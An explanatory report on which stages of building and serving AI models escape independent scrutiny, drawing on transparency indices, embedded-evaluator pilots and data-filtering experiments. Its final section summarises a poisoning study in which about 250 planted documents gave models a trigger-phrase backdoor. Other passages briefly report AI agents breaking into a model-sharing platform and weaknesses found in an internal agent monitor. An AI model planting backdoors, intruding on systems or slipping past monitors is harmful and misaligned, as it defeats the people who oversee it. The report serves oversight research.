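# Which stages of AI development escape scrutiny because they are hard to see

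## How an AI model is built and served, and what counts as scrutiny

A large language model is a program that writes text or code in reply to a request. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build these models over months and sell access to them through chatbots and connections that other firms' software can use. Anyone with an account can ask a released model questions and judge the answers. Outsiders can see far less of the work behind those answers: which text the company threw away before training, who wrote the examples that taught the model how to behave, what the company's staff do with unreleased models, and which chips and software run the models on sale.

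That gap matters if nobody independent examines the parts outsiders cannot see. A stage here means one step in making or running a model, from collecting data to answering users. Scrutiny means examination of a stage by someone with the access, independence and standing to find faults and get the company to act on them. A journalist who reads a company's published report does not meet this standard because they lack access, and neither does an employee who finds a fault, because they are not independent of the company.

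### From collected text to an answer on a screen

The best real example of the scale of building a chatbot is Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, a research non-profit in Seattle. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (*Olmo 3*, 2025) released the data, code, training logs and intermediate versions for every step, which the large commercial developers do not do.

Building a model starts with data collection. The developer runs crawlers, programs that copy web pages, and adds books, computer code, licensed archives and text generated by other models. Website owners can spot the crawlers in their server logs and licensors know what they licensed, but nobody outside the company sees the whole collection. Even when a developer names a source such as Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, outsiders do not know which of its pages the developer kept, as Islam and Zaman point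 out in *What Carries Forward?* (2026).

In data filtering, staff and software remove duplicates, junk, personal details and material the company does not want the model to learn, such as advice on making pathogens. The Olmo team drew a training mix of about 6 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) from a pool of 9 trillion that it had already cleaned. Normally only the developer can observe this step. Many of the companies that let anyone download their finished model do not release the filtering pipeline or the sources they rejected, according to *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026), the technical report on a model called Soofi S.

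Pretraining is the first and longest round of training. The model predicts the next token in the filtered text, and after each batch of predictions the training software adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. Pretraining the larger Olmo 3 model took about 47 days on up to 1,024 chips. Leading commercial runs use tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts. If a developer rents the chips from a cloud company, that company knows that a large job is running but not the details of the training.

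A pretrained model can continue a text but makes a poor assistant. Developers turn it into a better one through fine-tuning, which is further training that shapes its behaviour. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates good examples. In reinforcement learning, it produces its own attempts, and the training process rewards good ones and penalises bad ones based on human ratings or an automatic check, such as whether code runs. Much of the material for fine-tuning comes from data vendors, outside firms that sell developers human-written examples, ratings, or tasks with automatic graders. Each vendor sees the part it supplied, but only the developer sees how the parts are combined.

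Safety testing follows fine-tuning or, more often, alternates with it. Staff try to provoke harmful answers and measure dangerous skills. The company sometimes invites outside groups to join, and they test the versions it gives them. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* describes such tests on early versions of its models since GPT-4.

Internal deployment is the use of a model for real work inside the company that made it, before or without public release. Programmers write code with it, and researchers may use it to help build its successor. Staff can observe all this, but the public mostly cannot. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* singles out internal systems as something outsiders know especially little about.

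At release, the company connects the model to a chat window, web search, and filters that block some requests and answers, then opens the product to customers. Some developers also publish the model's weights. This stage is the easiest to observe because any customer can run tests.

Serving a model continues for as long as the model is in use. Each time a user types a question, software in a data centre loads the weights onto chips, adds instructions that the user does not see, and generates the answer token by token. Running a trained model in this way is called inference, and it leaves the weights unchanged. The hardware, software and settings used for inference are called inference infrastructure. The user sees the answer and usually the model's name, but has little chance of working out from a single answer which settings produced it.

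Real projects are messier than this sequence. Ettinger and colleagues split the base training into three stages and ran the fine-tuning steps several times with different settings. Internal use can also begin before the main safety tests. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, observes in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* that a test carried out after internal use has started does nothing to prevent misuse by insiders.

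### Four kinds of oversight

Suppose the imaginary company announces that it removed dangerous biology papers from its training data. This is disclosure, which means information a company publishes or gives to an authority. An outsider might then ask the finished chatbot hard questions about viruses. This is output testing, which judges a model by its answers and actions without examining how it was made. An auditor might also read the filtering code and a sample of the data that passed the filter, which is inspection of a process. A legal duty exists if a statute or binding order requires the company to do any of this and sets a penalty for failing to.

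People easily confuse these, and often use "transparency" for all of them. Within outside assessment, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) also distinguishes "verification", which confirms that a particular claim is true, from "evaluation", which measures the properties of a system or an organisation. Scores on a virology test would be an evaluation result, but they would not verify the company's claim about its data, because a model may fail such questions for reasons unrelated to the filter.

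A legal duty does not guarantee inspection either. California and the European Union require developers to publish summaries of their training data. Orr (2026), in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, argues that such laws leave the practices, standards and reasons behind the datasets hidden.

OpenAI shows how one kind of oversight can exist without the others. Before releasing GPT-5, it arranged for outside groups to assess the model's capabilities, including its skill at cyberattacks and its capacity for deception, mainly by testing its outputs. In November 2026 it went further and let four organisations work inside the company, as OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced. One of them will spend six weeks on site reviewing OpenAI's own alignment tests, which are meant to show whether a model does what its developers intend. According to Transluce's *Announcing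 an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, the aim is to find out how well those tests capture behaviour such as deception and manipulation. This counts as inspection because it examines the company's process. OpenAI had no legal duty to allow it, and Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that nobody was forcing the company to do so.

The missing duty soon mattered in practice. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that the pilot looked much more restrictive. Apollo Research, another of the four, had planned to place six people at OpenAI for four months to look at training, evaluations and internal deployment. Its head of research, Alex Meinke, then complained that OpenAI treated the whole assignment as "one part of one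 model's training". OpenAI's head of research, Mark Chen, called this a mischaracterisation of the initial access the company had intended, according to Faisal's *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (2026). The talks were still going on in early December. Whoever is right, Apollo can appeal only to an agreement, not to a statute. It did secure the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work, which Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats as essential. Without that right, the disagreement over scope might have stayed private.

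### The visibility explanation and its rivals

The visibility explanation is the hypothesis that a stage gets little scrutiny because outsiders cannot easily observe it. It claims both that hard-to-observe stages get little scrutiny and that the difficulty of observing them is the cause. The pattern is not hard to find. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), a yearly scoring of what developers disclose, found that companies were most opaque about their training data, their computing power, and how people use the model after release.

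It is harder to establish that stages escape scrutiny because they are hard to see. If that is right, making a stage easier to see should bring more scrutiny even when nothing else about the stage changes. Public datasets offer some support. C4 is a large collection of filtered web text that anyone can download. Dodge and colleagues (2021), whose audit Islam and Zaman cite, found test questions mixed into the training text and a filter that disproportionately removed writing associated with minorities. Visibility clearly helped by giving researchers access, but access is only part of scrutiny, and nobody who used C4 had to change anything because of the audit. The apparel and minerals industries offer a larger test, because campaigners and governments have forced companies to reveal distant suppliers, and we can ask whether effective checks followed.

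A simpler, competing explanation is that companies withhold information they have and could share. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* accepts that there are legitimate reasons for not disclosing information about data, including intellectual property and security, but adds that nondisclosure can also hide the use of copyrighted or unlicensed material. The two explanations overlap, because secrecy is one way a stage becomes hard to see. But if the only problem is that a stage is hard to see, outsiders overlook it or cannot tell what to ask for. When companies are withholding information, outsiders know what they want and ask for it, but get a refusal or redacted pages.

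Some evidence suggests that developers are withholding information. Islam and Zaman checked the documents for 41 models or groups of models against 24 requirements for disclosing how pretraining was done. They also compared successive releases within the same model family. Disclosure fell in 11 of the 24 comparisons, rose in six and stayed level in seven. The report on Meta's first Llama model named its data sources and the share of each; later Llama reports give no equivalent breakdown. Data sources do not become harder to observe from one release to the next, so it is hard to explain the change except as a choice about what to publish. The documents do not give the motive. Distinguishing fear of rivals from fear of lawsuits would require testimony from insiders or evidence about timing, such as whether disclosure fell after copyright suits began.

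The negotiations over outside evaluators are more direct evidence of motive. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI publicly endorsed editorial independence for these evaluators. But Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) cites two people familiar with the talks who said both companies privately sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, for fear of exposing trade secrets. Another sign of withholding is that companies have shown auditors information in confidence that they would not publish. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the participating companies shared their most capable internal models and a range of non-public information, then decided which of that information METR could make public. If trade secrecy is the real obstacle, confidential access should remove much of it, and *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*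 (2026) notes that other high-stakes fields already let regulators verify information that the public may not read.

Cost could explain the gap even without secrecy. Rebuilding a leading model to check a single technical decision would take hundreds of millions of dollars, and Brundage and colleagues expect audits to cost more as the required confidence rises. Outsiders may also lack the expertise, computing power and tools to use what they receive. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (2026) considers these three shortages under-discussed in legal disputes over AI. Good evidence of such obstacles would be a stage that a developer has opened but outsiders still don't examine. Olmo 3 is a fair place to look. Reading its filtering code takes little more than time and skill, whereas Ettinger and colleagues put the computing bill for one run of the larger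 model at $2.75 million. If researchers study the filters but never repeat the run, cost explains why they don't repeat it, but we can't draw any conclusion from this about the stages that commercial developers keep closed.

The unexamined stages may carry less risk, in which case examiners are right to focus elsewhere. METR accepts that testing at release suits products that mainly endanger the customer, such as cars and toys. It argues that powerful AI is different because thieves can steal a model before release, insiders can misuse it, and it may act against its developers' wishes while still in training. If inspectors got full access to a hidden stage and found little wrong, that would support the lower-risk explanation. A lack of reported faults at a stage nobody has inspected is much weaker evidence, since faults there would seldom be reported.

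The last rival view is that output testing already covers the earlier stages, because any fault that matters will show up in the finished model's behaviour. One could test this by planting a fault early in training and asking testers who have only the finished model to find it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a similar experiment, in which researchers fine-tuned models to sound warm. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as unsafe medical advice, but scored about the same on standard benchmarks. This is evidence against the usual tests, but less clearly against output testing in general, because testers who looked for the errors could have found them in the models' answers. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) goes further. It discusses the Hugging Face incident of July 2026,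 in which OpenAI agents broke into a platform for sharing AI models, and argues that tests of the final version could not have caught it because the trouble arose much earlier in development. Apollo does embedded evaluation itself, so it has a stake in this conclusion, but that does not make its point about timing wrong.

These explanations may apply to different stages. Little might be said about data sources because developers withhold the information, while training runs might not be repeated because of their cost.

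### Five questions for each stage

The evidence therefore has to come stage by stage. The same five questions apply to data filtering, to the vendors of fine-tuning data, to internal deployment and to inference infrastructure:

1. What happens there?
2. What do developers disclose about it?
3. Who checks?
4. What has gone wrong?
5. Would output testing have caught it?

The answers to the second and third questions help separate withheld information from information nobody has sought, and the fourth helps show whether the stage really is low-risk. The fifth is easy to answer too generously, because almost anyone can design a question that exposes a fault once it is known. The fair comparison is with the tests someone would have run without knowing about the fault.

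## What developers disclose and test at each stage

The Foundation Model Transparency Index is the fullest count of what AI companies disclose. Researchers at Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT have published it three times since 2023, most recently in December 2025. They use "foundation model" to mean a large general-purpose model on which companies build chatbots and other products. Surveys from 2025 and 2026 focus more narrowly on which safety tests developers run and publish.

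### How the index works

For the 2025 edition, Wan and colleagues asked 100 yes-or-no questions, called indicators, about the flagship models of 13 companies. Each satisfactory disclosure earns one point. The 34 "upstream" indicators cover what goes into a model, mainly data, computing power and training methods. The 30 "model" indicators cover the model itself, its measured abilities and risks, and its release. The 36 "downstream" indicators cover what happens after release, such as who uses the model, what the company forbids and how it handles misuse.

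Developers are asked to name the five largest public datasets that went into the model and to say whether anyone outside the company can get direct access to the training data. Earlier editions gave credit for saying that a language model was capable of "text generation", but a company now has to list the skills it deliberately trained for. A developer that rents its computers can still earn the point for energy use if it explains that it doesn't have the figure and names the cloud company that does.

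The team contacted 23 companies. Seven of them (AI21 Labs, Amazon, Google, IBM, Meta, OpenAI and Writer) wrote their own reports, and the team compiled reports on six more (Alibaba, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Midjourney, Mistral and xAI) from public documents. Two researchers then scored every item independently. They agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 decisions and settled the other 138 by discussion. Each company had a week to respond to its draft score, and the resulting corrections and extra disclosures raised the average score by almost ten points.

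High agreement shows only that the two scorers read the disclosures in the same way; the disclosures could still be false. A company gets the point for publishing enough detail, whether or not anyone has inspected the data or machines it describes, so the index measures disclosure much more than scrutiny. Its categories also fit the four stages of this inquiry only loosely, and none is devoted to internal deployment. Three indicators cover how a company processes its data, which includes filtering, but the published breakdown gives no separate score for them. Some of the data-acquisition indicators concern the people and firms that write training examples, and one release indicator covers quantization, which compresses a model so that it costs less to run.

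### Scores from training data to daily use

The 13 companies averaged just under 41 points out of 100. The table shows the average for each part of the index as a share of the points available, alongside the 2024 shares.

| Part of the index | Indicators in 2025 | Mean points in 2025 | Share in 2025 | Share in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upstream | 34 | 9.2 | 27% | 46% |
| Model | 30 | 13.8 | 46% | 61% |
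| Downstream | 36 | 17.8 | 49% | 65% |

Companies disclose least about the upstream part, how they make a model, and almost equal amounts about the other two parts. IBM raises the upstream average by earning all 34 points. The other 12 companies average about seven points, or 21%, and two of them, Midjourney and Mistral, earned none.

The finer categories show the same divide. Companies earned an average of 15% of the points for data properties, which include the size of the training data, its languages and subjects, and whether an outsider could rebuild it. Eight of the 13 earned none. Companies averaged 26% for computing power and 31% for data acquisition. Only IBM named the sources of its licensed data, although the press has reported many licensing deals. By contrast, companies averaged 69% for release and 75% for downstream mitigations, which include the defences they offer to firms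 building on the model. All 13 published terms of use and a log of changes to the model.

### Hard to see, or withheld?

A low disclosure score cannot prove that a step is naturally hard to see, because disclosure is much of what would make the step visible. Companies do say least about the steps that outsiders cannot watch, which seems to fit the visibility explanation, but treating these figures as proof of it would be close to circular.

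Companies disclose little about what happens after release, even though the public can then use the model. They earned only 25% of the points for usage data and 29% for impact, which covers the products and customers that depend on the model. These scores are about as low as the score for computing power. Poor visibility could still explain them, because a company's usage logs are as closed to outsiders as its training data, but the hard-to-see parts of development would then include some that come after release.

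The reply does not explain why companies differ, though. Outsiders cannot see Anthropic's usage logs or its training records without the company's help. Yet Anthropic earned 60% of the points for usage data, partly by publishing an analysis of a million conversations, and none for computing power or data properties. Writer, which sells models to businesses, earned every point for computing power, while OpenAI earned none. IBM met every upstream indicator. Its data centres are as hard for outsiders to see into as OpenAI's, so that difficulty cannot account for a gap that wide.

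IBM shows that a company can publish all of this information, but it is an imperfect precedent for the largest developers. It put the full cost of its Granite 3 8B model at $10 million, far below the cost of a leading model, and rivals presumably have less to gain from copying it. Publishing the same information might do much more commercial harm to OpenAI or Google. Wan and colleagues also observe that the developers of the models thought to have used the most computing power say the least about how much they used. (They disclose that their home institutions at Stanford have a partnership with IBM and say it did not affect the scores.)

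The companies appear to have withheld information deliberately, since the questions were precise enough for them to know what the researchers wanted. Anthropic gave the same reply for 27 indicators, saying that the information is proprietary and that it keeps it private to protect its competitive position and intellectual property. Amazon acknowledged that it does not disclose the information for 33 indicators, and Google did so for 30. Google sometimes gave specific reasons, arguing that publishing the amount of computation behind a model, together with other details, could help rivals and attackers work out its methods, and that details of training data could help people plant harmful material in it.

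Companies sometimes leave out information for reasons other than a refusal to share it. Google also pointed out that the industry has no standard way to report environmental impact, and IBM and Writer said they lack information about how their business customers use their models. No company disclosed how much its training data overlaps with the questions used to test its model, and readers can't tell from a blank score whether a company measured the overlap without reporting it or never measured it.

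Wan and colleagues suggest that copyright suits discourage openness about data and that competition discourages openness about computing power. The two reasons complement each other, since a copyright suit gives a company little reason to hide how many chips it used. But both apply to the whole industry, so they don't explain why some firms disclose almost everything and others almost nothing. The researchers conclude that company choice is a core factor. Customers may influence that choice. The three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, sell mainly to other businesses, which take on risk when they build a product on someone else's model and so have reason to ask what went into it. Customers don't fully explain the differences, though, because Amazon also sells to businesses and scored 39.

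For the 2024 edition, the researchers asked companies to submit reports instead of relying only on what was already public. Companies disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each, including some on data labour and computing power. This supports a mild form of the visibility explanation, in which information stays hidden partly because nobody has asked the right person a clear question.

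More thorough searching revealed little more about the upstream stages. For the six companies that wrote no report in 2025, the team ran an AI agent alongside its own search of public documents. The agent found an average of 8.7 downstream items per company that the team had missed, but only 0.5 upstream items. The team attributes this to upstream facts being in a few long technical documents, which people read well. There may also have been little upstream information left to find.

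### The fall from 58 to 41

The average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 41 in 2025. Stanford HAI's announcement of the latest results, *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), led with the drop and described the industry as withholding key information. The drop is much harder to interpret than that headline suggests.

The indicators changed along with the companies' behaviour. Of the 100 indicators in 2025, 55 were new, the team rewrote, split or merged another 36, and nine stayed the same. The team also tightened several standards, so a company could have disclosed the same information as the year before and still lost points.

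The list of companies also changed. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI joined in 2025 and averaged about 22 points, while the companies that dropped out had scored slightly higher in 2024 than those that stayed. Among the nine companies in both editions, the average fell from about 55 to 49. Lower scores at the same companies therefore account for only about six points of the 17-point drop, and those six reflect changes in the questions as well as changes in disclosure. Some companies' scores changed far more than the average. Meta fell from 60 to 31 and Mistral from 55 to 18, while IBM rose from 64 to 95 and Writer from 56 to 72.

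The share of contacted companies that agreed to write reports fell from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025, according to the website of Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). This affects the scores, because a company writing its own report can reveal facts that no search would find. For 59% of the upstream indicators in 2025, only companies that had written their own reports earned a point, compared with 17% of the model indicators and 22% of the downstream indicators.

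Some companies have given less information than before when asked the same question. AI21 Labs reported in 2024 that it had trained its model on 1.2 trillion tokens, but it gave no figure for its new model in 2025. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its computing provider in 2024 and named no provider in 2025. Meta had once stated how many chips it used, but for Llama 4 it gave only the type of chip and the total hours of use. The answers concern different models, so no company was concealing a fact it had already published. Wan and colleagues offer these cases as examples and give no overall rate. Islam and Zaman's comparison of successive models, which applied the same requirements to each, is better evidence that disclosure has declined.

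The order of the three parts is better supported than the size of the drop, because upstream came last in both 2024 and 2025, even though most of the questions changed in between.

### What safety tests cover

A developer can describe tests of its finished model without revealing how it built the model, so testing should be easier to document than training. Twelve of the 13 companies in the index published results from tests of their models' abilities. Only four (AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) tested for risks before release and published the results at release. Five named the outside parties they hired to assess risks. IBM was the only company to release the code and prompts needed to repeat its risk evaluation, and no company released them for its tests of safeguards.

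Visibility doesn't easily explain the gap between twelve and four. Developers can test ability and risk on the same finished model, so neither result is naturally harder for outsiders to see. Wan and colleagues argue, more convincingly, that good ability scores help to sell a model, whereas a published risk could help somebody sue.

Model cards, which describe a model and its test results, show a similar imbalance. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) checked 100 model cards for a list of topics. Technical topics appeared in more than 90% of them, while topics critical to safety often appeared in fewer than half. This count doesn't measure how well the cards covered each topic.

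Longer documents don't necessarily contain more outside scrutiny. Anthropic's 2025 system card for its Opus and Sonnet models runs to 122 pages. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) counted 36 pages on the most severe risks, 29 on whether the models behave as intended, and two on evaluations by outsiders. Page counts are a crude measure because a short summary may represent months of work, but the card still gives readers far more information about Anthropic's findings than about anyone else's.

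*Position* (2026), a paper on preventing AI-generated child sexual abuse material, looked for public cards for 14 widely used image and video generators and found none for Midjourney, Grok Imagine, Pika or Luma. Of the cards it found, only those for OpenAI's Sora models had sections dedicated to child safety. The paper cautions that a missing document does not prove a developer lacks safeguards. But millions of people can see what the four products without cards make, and that visibility has not been enough to get their makers to publish basic safety documents.

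Developers also disclose little about AI agents, programs in which a model plans and carries out tasks with the help of other software. The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* describes a survey in which only four of the 13 agents with the highest levels of autonomy had any published safety evaluation. Only four agents in the whole survey had their own system card. A card for the underlying model is a poor substitute because, as lead author Leon Staufer points out, important behaviour also comes from the agent's planning, tools and memory.

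Even when developers publish test results, outsiders can seldom repeat the tests. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three leading developers' reports from spring 2025 with a checklist for reporting tests of chemical and biological knowledge. All three included some of the recommended details, but inconsistently, and a few appeared in none of them. A year later, *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026) similarly reported that developers typically publish scores, summaries or selected examples, but not enough for an independent researcher to rerun the evaluation. It also found exceptions, including an evaluation in which Anthropic used a fixed set of about 100,000 web documents so that the test would give comparable results each time.

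Secrecy is only one obstacle to repeating a developer's tests. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a review by a Norwegian research institute, found that outsiders could not reproduce several of the strongest results Anthropic reported for those models in 2026. Some depended on Anthropic's private testing software or on settings that customers cannot use. Others needed a great deal of computing power, an expense that would remain even if Anthropic published everything. The review found similar practices across the industry and rated Anthropic's card above those of OpenAI and Google for its comparisons between models and its information on whether test material had leaked into training. Output testing, supposedly the open part of the process, is therefore partly closed, because outsiders can question the model on sale but often cannot run the tests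 behind the published scores.

Most of this testing focuses on the finished model. Twelve companies had published policies for managing severe risks by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), and those policies commit them to testing whether a model is approaching dangerous levels of ability. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) notes that outside evaluators have also mostly tested models through external interfaces before public release. This reveals little about a company's internal systems. When METR examined Anthropic's internal system for monitoring its agents in March 2026, it found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. One small assessment can't show how common such faults are, but it is some evidence that a lack of faults isn't why examiners ignore internal systems.

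The most recent broad survey is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), for which a panel of seven experts graded nine companies on evidence gathered up to June 2026. The Institute is a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, and the grades are matters of judgement, but the findings behind them are more concrete. No company had run a controlled trial of how much its flagship model would help people cause harm. Almost none had obtained a truly independent review of its safety evaluations, and developers sometimes paid for the outside testing that did take place. Only OpenAI disclosed how its outside testing related to internal deployment, saying that the testing "was only completed after some period of broad internal use".

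That survey's design supports the visibility explanation better than any of its grades do. None of its 37 indicators covers how a company filters its pretraining data or checks the vendors of its fine-tuning data. The Future of Life Institute says it chose indicators on which the available evidence showed meaningful differences between companies. For example, it considers protecting model weights critical, but it left out spending on that security because companies rarely disclose it. By withholding information, companies can therefore influence what independent examiners try to assess, even when the examiners know that the missing part matters.

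## How training data are filtered, and who checks the filters

A data filter can fail by leaving in text the developer wanted out or by removing text worth keeping. Both mistakes are hard to find later, because the missed text is a tiny part of an enormous training set and the removed text is no longer in it. Anyone checking a filter therefore needs either the developer's records from running it, or the raw data and the code to run it again.

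### From raw pages to a training set

Developers often begin by excluding whole websites. OpenAI's *Privacy designed with intelligence* (2025) describes excluding sites known for spam, illegal content or harmful material, along with sites that mainly collect personal data, before the company looks for duplicates. Someone has to choose which sites to exclude, and anyone judging those choices later would need to see the list.

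In deduplication, software computes a short fingerprint for each document and deletes extra copies with the same fingerprint. To find near-copies, such as one news story on twenty websites, the software compares runs of words, and the developer's engineers decide how much overlap makes two pages duplicates. Language models are more likely to reproduce text that appears many times in their training data, and the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives this as the reason for deduplication. If the engineers save the fingerprints and a count of deletions, somebody else can check the step afterwards.

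Language detection uses a small program to estimate how likely a page is to be in a given language. C4, the public dataset mentioned earlier, includes only pages rated at least 99% likely to be English. A cut-off that high excludes pages that mix languages and pages in dialects that were rare in the program's training data. Recording the score for each page would be useful and take little storage.

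Quality scoring starts with crude rules about length and format and usually ends with a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples to sort text into groups. DCLM, another public dataset, kept roughly the top tenth of pages as ranked by such a classifier. The classifier's examples of good writing were answers to instructions and popular explanations from a Reddit forum. The engineers chose both the examples and the cut-off, so "quality" here means resemblance to text they liked. They tested their choices by training models on different versions of the data, and the results are another record that a developer can keep or publish.

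Developers combine several tools to remove harmful or private material. A blocklist deletes any page that contains a listed term, whatever the context. A classifier scores each page, and the pipeline deletes pages above a threshold. Software can blank out personal data, such as a phone number, and keep the rest of the page. Developers can also compare files with the fingerprints of known illegal material. Most pretraining uses only simple rules that remove a small amount of text, such as pages from particular addresses or with explicit profanity, according to *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026).

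Public classifiers come with a default threshold for rejecting pages, and a company that reuses one without adjusting it leaves that decision to whoever built the tool. The best record of this step would be a sample of rejected pages with their scores, but developers also have the most reason to keep that record private, because it gathers the most dangerous and most personal text in one place.

### Why a good filter still makes millions of mistakes

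If 0.1% of a collection of one billion documents is harmful, it contains one million harmful documents. A filter that catches 95% of these and wrongly removes 2% of the rest would remove 950,000 harmful documents and miss 50,000. It would also remove about 20 million harmless ones, so less than 5% of the documents it removed would be harmful.

The engineers can change this balance by moving the threshold. The table adds a lenient and a strict setting with invented but plausible error rates.

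| Setting | Harmful documents caught | Harmless documents wrongly removed | Harmful documents left | Harmless documents lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 80% | 0.2% | 200,000 | 2 million |
| Middle | 95% | 2% | 50,000 | 20 million |
| Strict | 99% | 10% | 10,000 | 100 million |

As a filter gets stricter, it discards more harmless documents for each additional harmful one it catches. Moving from the lenient setting to the middle one loses about 120 harmless documents for every additional harmful one caught, and moving from middle to strict loses about 2,000. The choice of setting depends on how bad it is to miss a harmful document compared with losing a harmless one, which is a judgement about values as much as engineering.

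A second check can reduce the trade-off. Suppose a better classifier rechecks everything the middle setting flagged, correctly restoring 90% of the harmless documents and mistakenly restoring 5% of the harmful ones. The number of harmless documents lost falls from 20 million to 2 million, while the number of harmful documents left in the collection rises from 50,000 to 97,500. The second classifier can be slow and need a lot of computing power because it processes only 2% of the collection.

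### Experiments on removing dangerous knowledge

Researchers can find out what a filter does to a model by training two otherwise identical models, one on filtered data and one on unfiltered data. Two groups published such experiments in August 2025.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to stop models from learning biology that could help someone build a weapon. They used a language model to list key terms from 24,453 documents on relevant subjects, then searched the training data for documents containing at least two of the terms. Their strongest filter deleted all of these, which came to 8.42% of the documents in the main phase of pretraining and 9.36% in a shorter final phase. In a weaker version, a classifier checked the documents flagged in the final phase and restored those it classed as harmless, which cut the share removed in that phase to 4.96%. The filtering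 used less than 1% as much computing power as training.

Each model had 6.9 billion weights and trained on 550 billion tokens. When the models had to judge each possible answer without seeing the others, those trained on filtered data did about as well as guessing. Their general knowledge showed no clear decline. The researchers then attacked the models by fine-tuning them on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text the filters had removed. The models trained on filtered data resisted for up to 10,000 training steps, more than ten times as long as models protected by the best existing methods applied after pretraining.

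This protection was much weaker when a question came with a passage containing the answer, because a filtered model could use the passage. A model with web search may therefore find what the filter removed. No defence in the study withstood fine-tuning combined with a supplied passage. The models were also small by commercial standards and had not been trained as chatbots, and the questions covered harmless stand-ins for weapons knowledge.

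Filtering may not work for every kind of harm. Earlier research found that removing toxic text sometimes made models easier to prompt into producing it. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works on precise facts, which a model can learn only from a small set of documents, but not on general tendencies, such as being rude or helping with crimes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* similarly suggests that filtering works better on broad fields of knowledge than on narrower behaviours.

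*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) compared six methods of finding text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It graded most of them by F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a classifier finds more of the harmful documents and flags fewer harmless ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a large model following written rules, scored highest at 0.96. Running it over the whole collection would have cost too much, so the team used a much smaller model that scored 0.94.

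The researchers then tried using the large model to check the small one's decisions, but this worked worse than the small one alone. Training on data filtered by both slightly increased the resulting model's dangerous knowledge. An auditor who had seen only the F1 scores would have recommended the wrong filter. The researchers suggest that their test documents, which language models had written, differed too much from real web pages.

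Such scores are also hard to trust because harmful text is rare. On a test with equal numbers of harmful and harmless documents, the middle setting in the worked example would have an F1 score of 0.96. On the full billion documents, where harmless ones outnumber harmful ones by about a thousand to one, its F1 score would be 0.09.

With the small classifier and a threshold of 0.939, accuracy on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Chen and colleagues describe this as a 33% reduction, which is the fall in the score above the 25% earned by guessing, from 8.7 points to 5.8. Tests of prose, code, mathematics and general knowledge showed no significant drop. The experiment supports filtering, but the effect is modest, and part of any score above chance may come from skill at taking tests. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scores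 46% on the biology questions from the same benchmark.

In 2026 researchers studied how precisely and how early developers should filter. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens instead of whole documents, which saves the harmless parts of a mixed page. They used medical knowledge as a safe substitute for dangerous knowledge. In their models with 1.8 billion weights, filtering set back learning about medicine as much as a 7,000-fold cut in computing power would, while knowledge of related subjects survived, according to a summary of the paper. They also report that a developer could restore the missing knowledge with fairly few resources, for instance for trusted users, while an attacker would still need many. In one set of tests in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, models were safest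 when the safety measures began at the start of pretraining. Fixing a bad filter halfway through a run may therefore not repair all the damage.

All these researchers could measure the effect of filtering because they had an unfiltered model for comparison. Outsiders who test a commercial model have no unfiltered version of it, so they cannot tell whether a filter explains a wrong answer about viruses. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes experiments on pretraining data, such as these comparisons, as costly, prone to error and slow to give results.

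### A few bad documents, and data that look clean

In the worked example, 50,000 harmful documents got past the filter, in a collection of nearly a billion. Even that small a share could matter, because an experiment on data poisoning, which means planting text to give a model a hidden behaviour, suggests that a document's influence may not shrink as the collection grows.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, the largest on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. At every size, about 250 poisoned documents were enough to make a model produce gibberish whenever a particular phrase appeared in a request. Researchers had generally assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed share of the training data, which would make large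 models harder to poison. If an attacker needs only a roughly fixed number of documents, larger collections offer little protection and provide more places to plant text.

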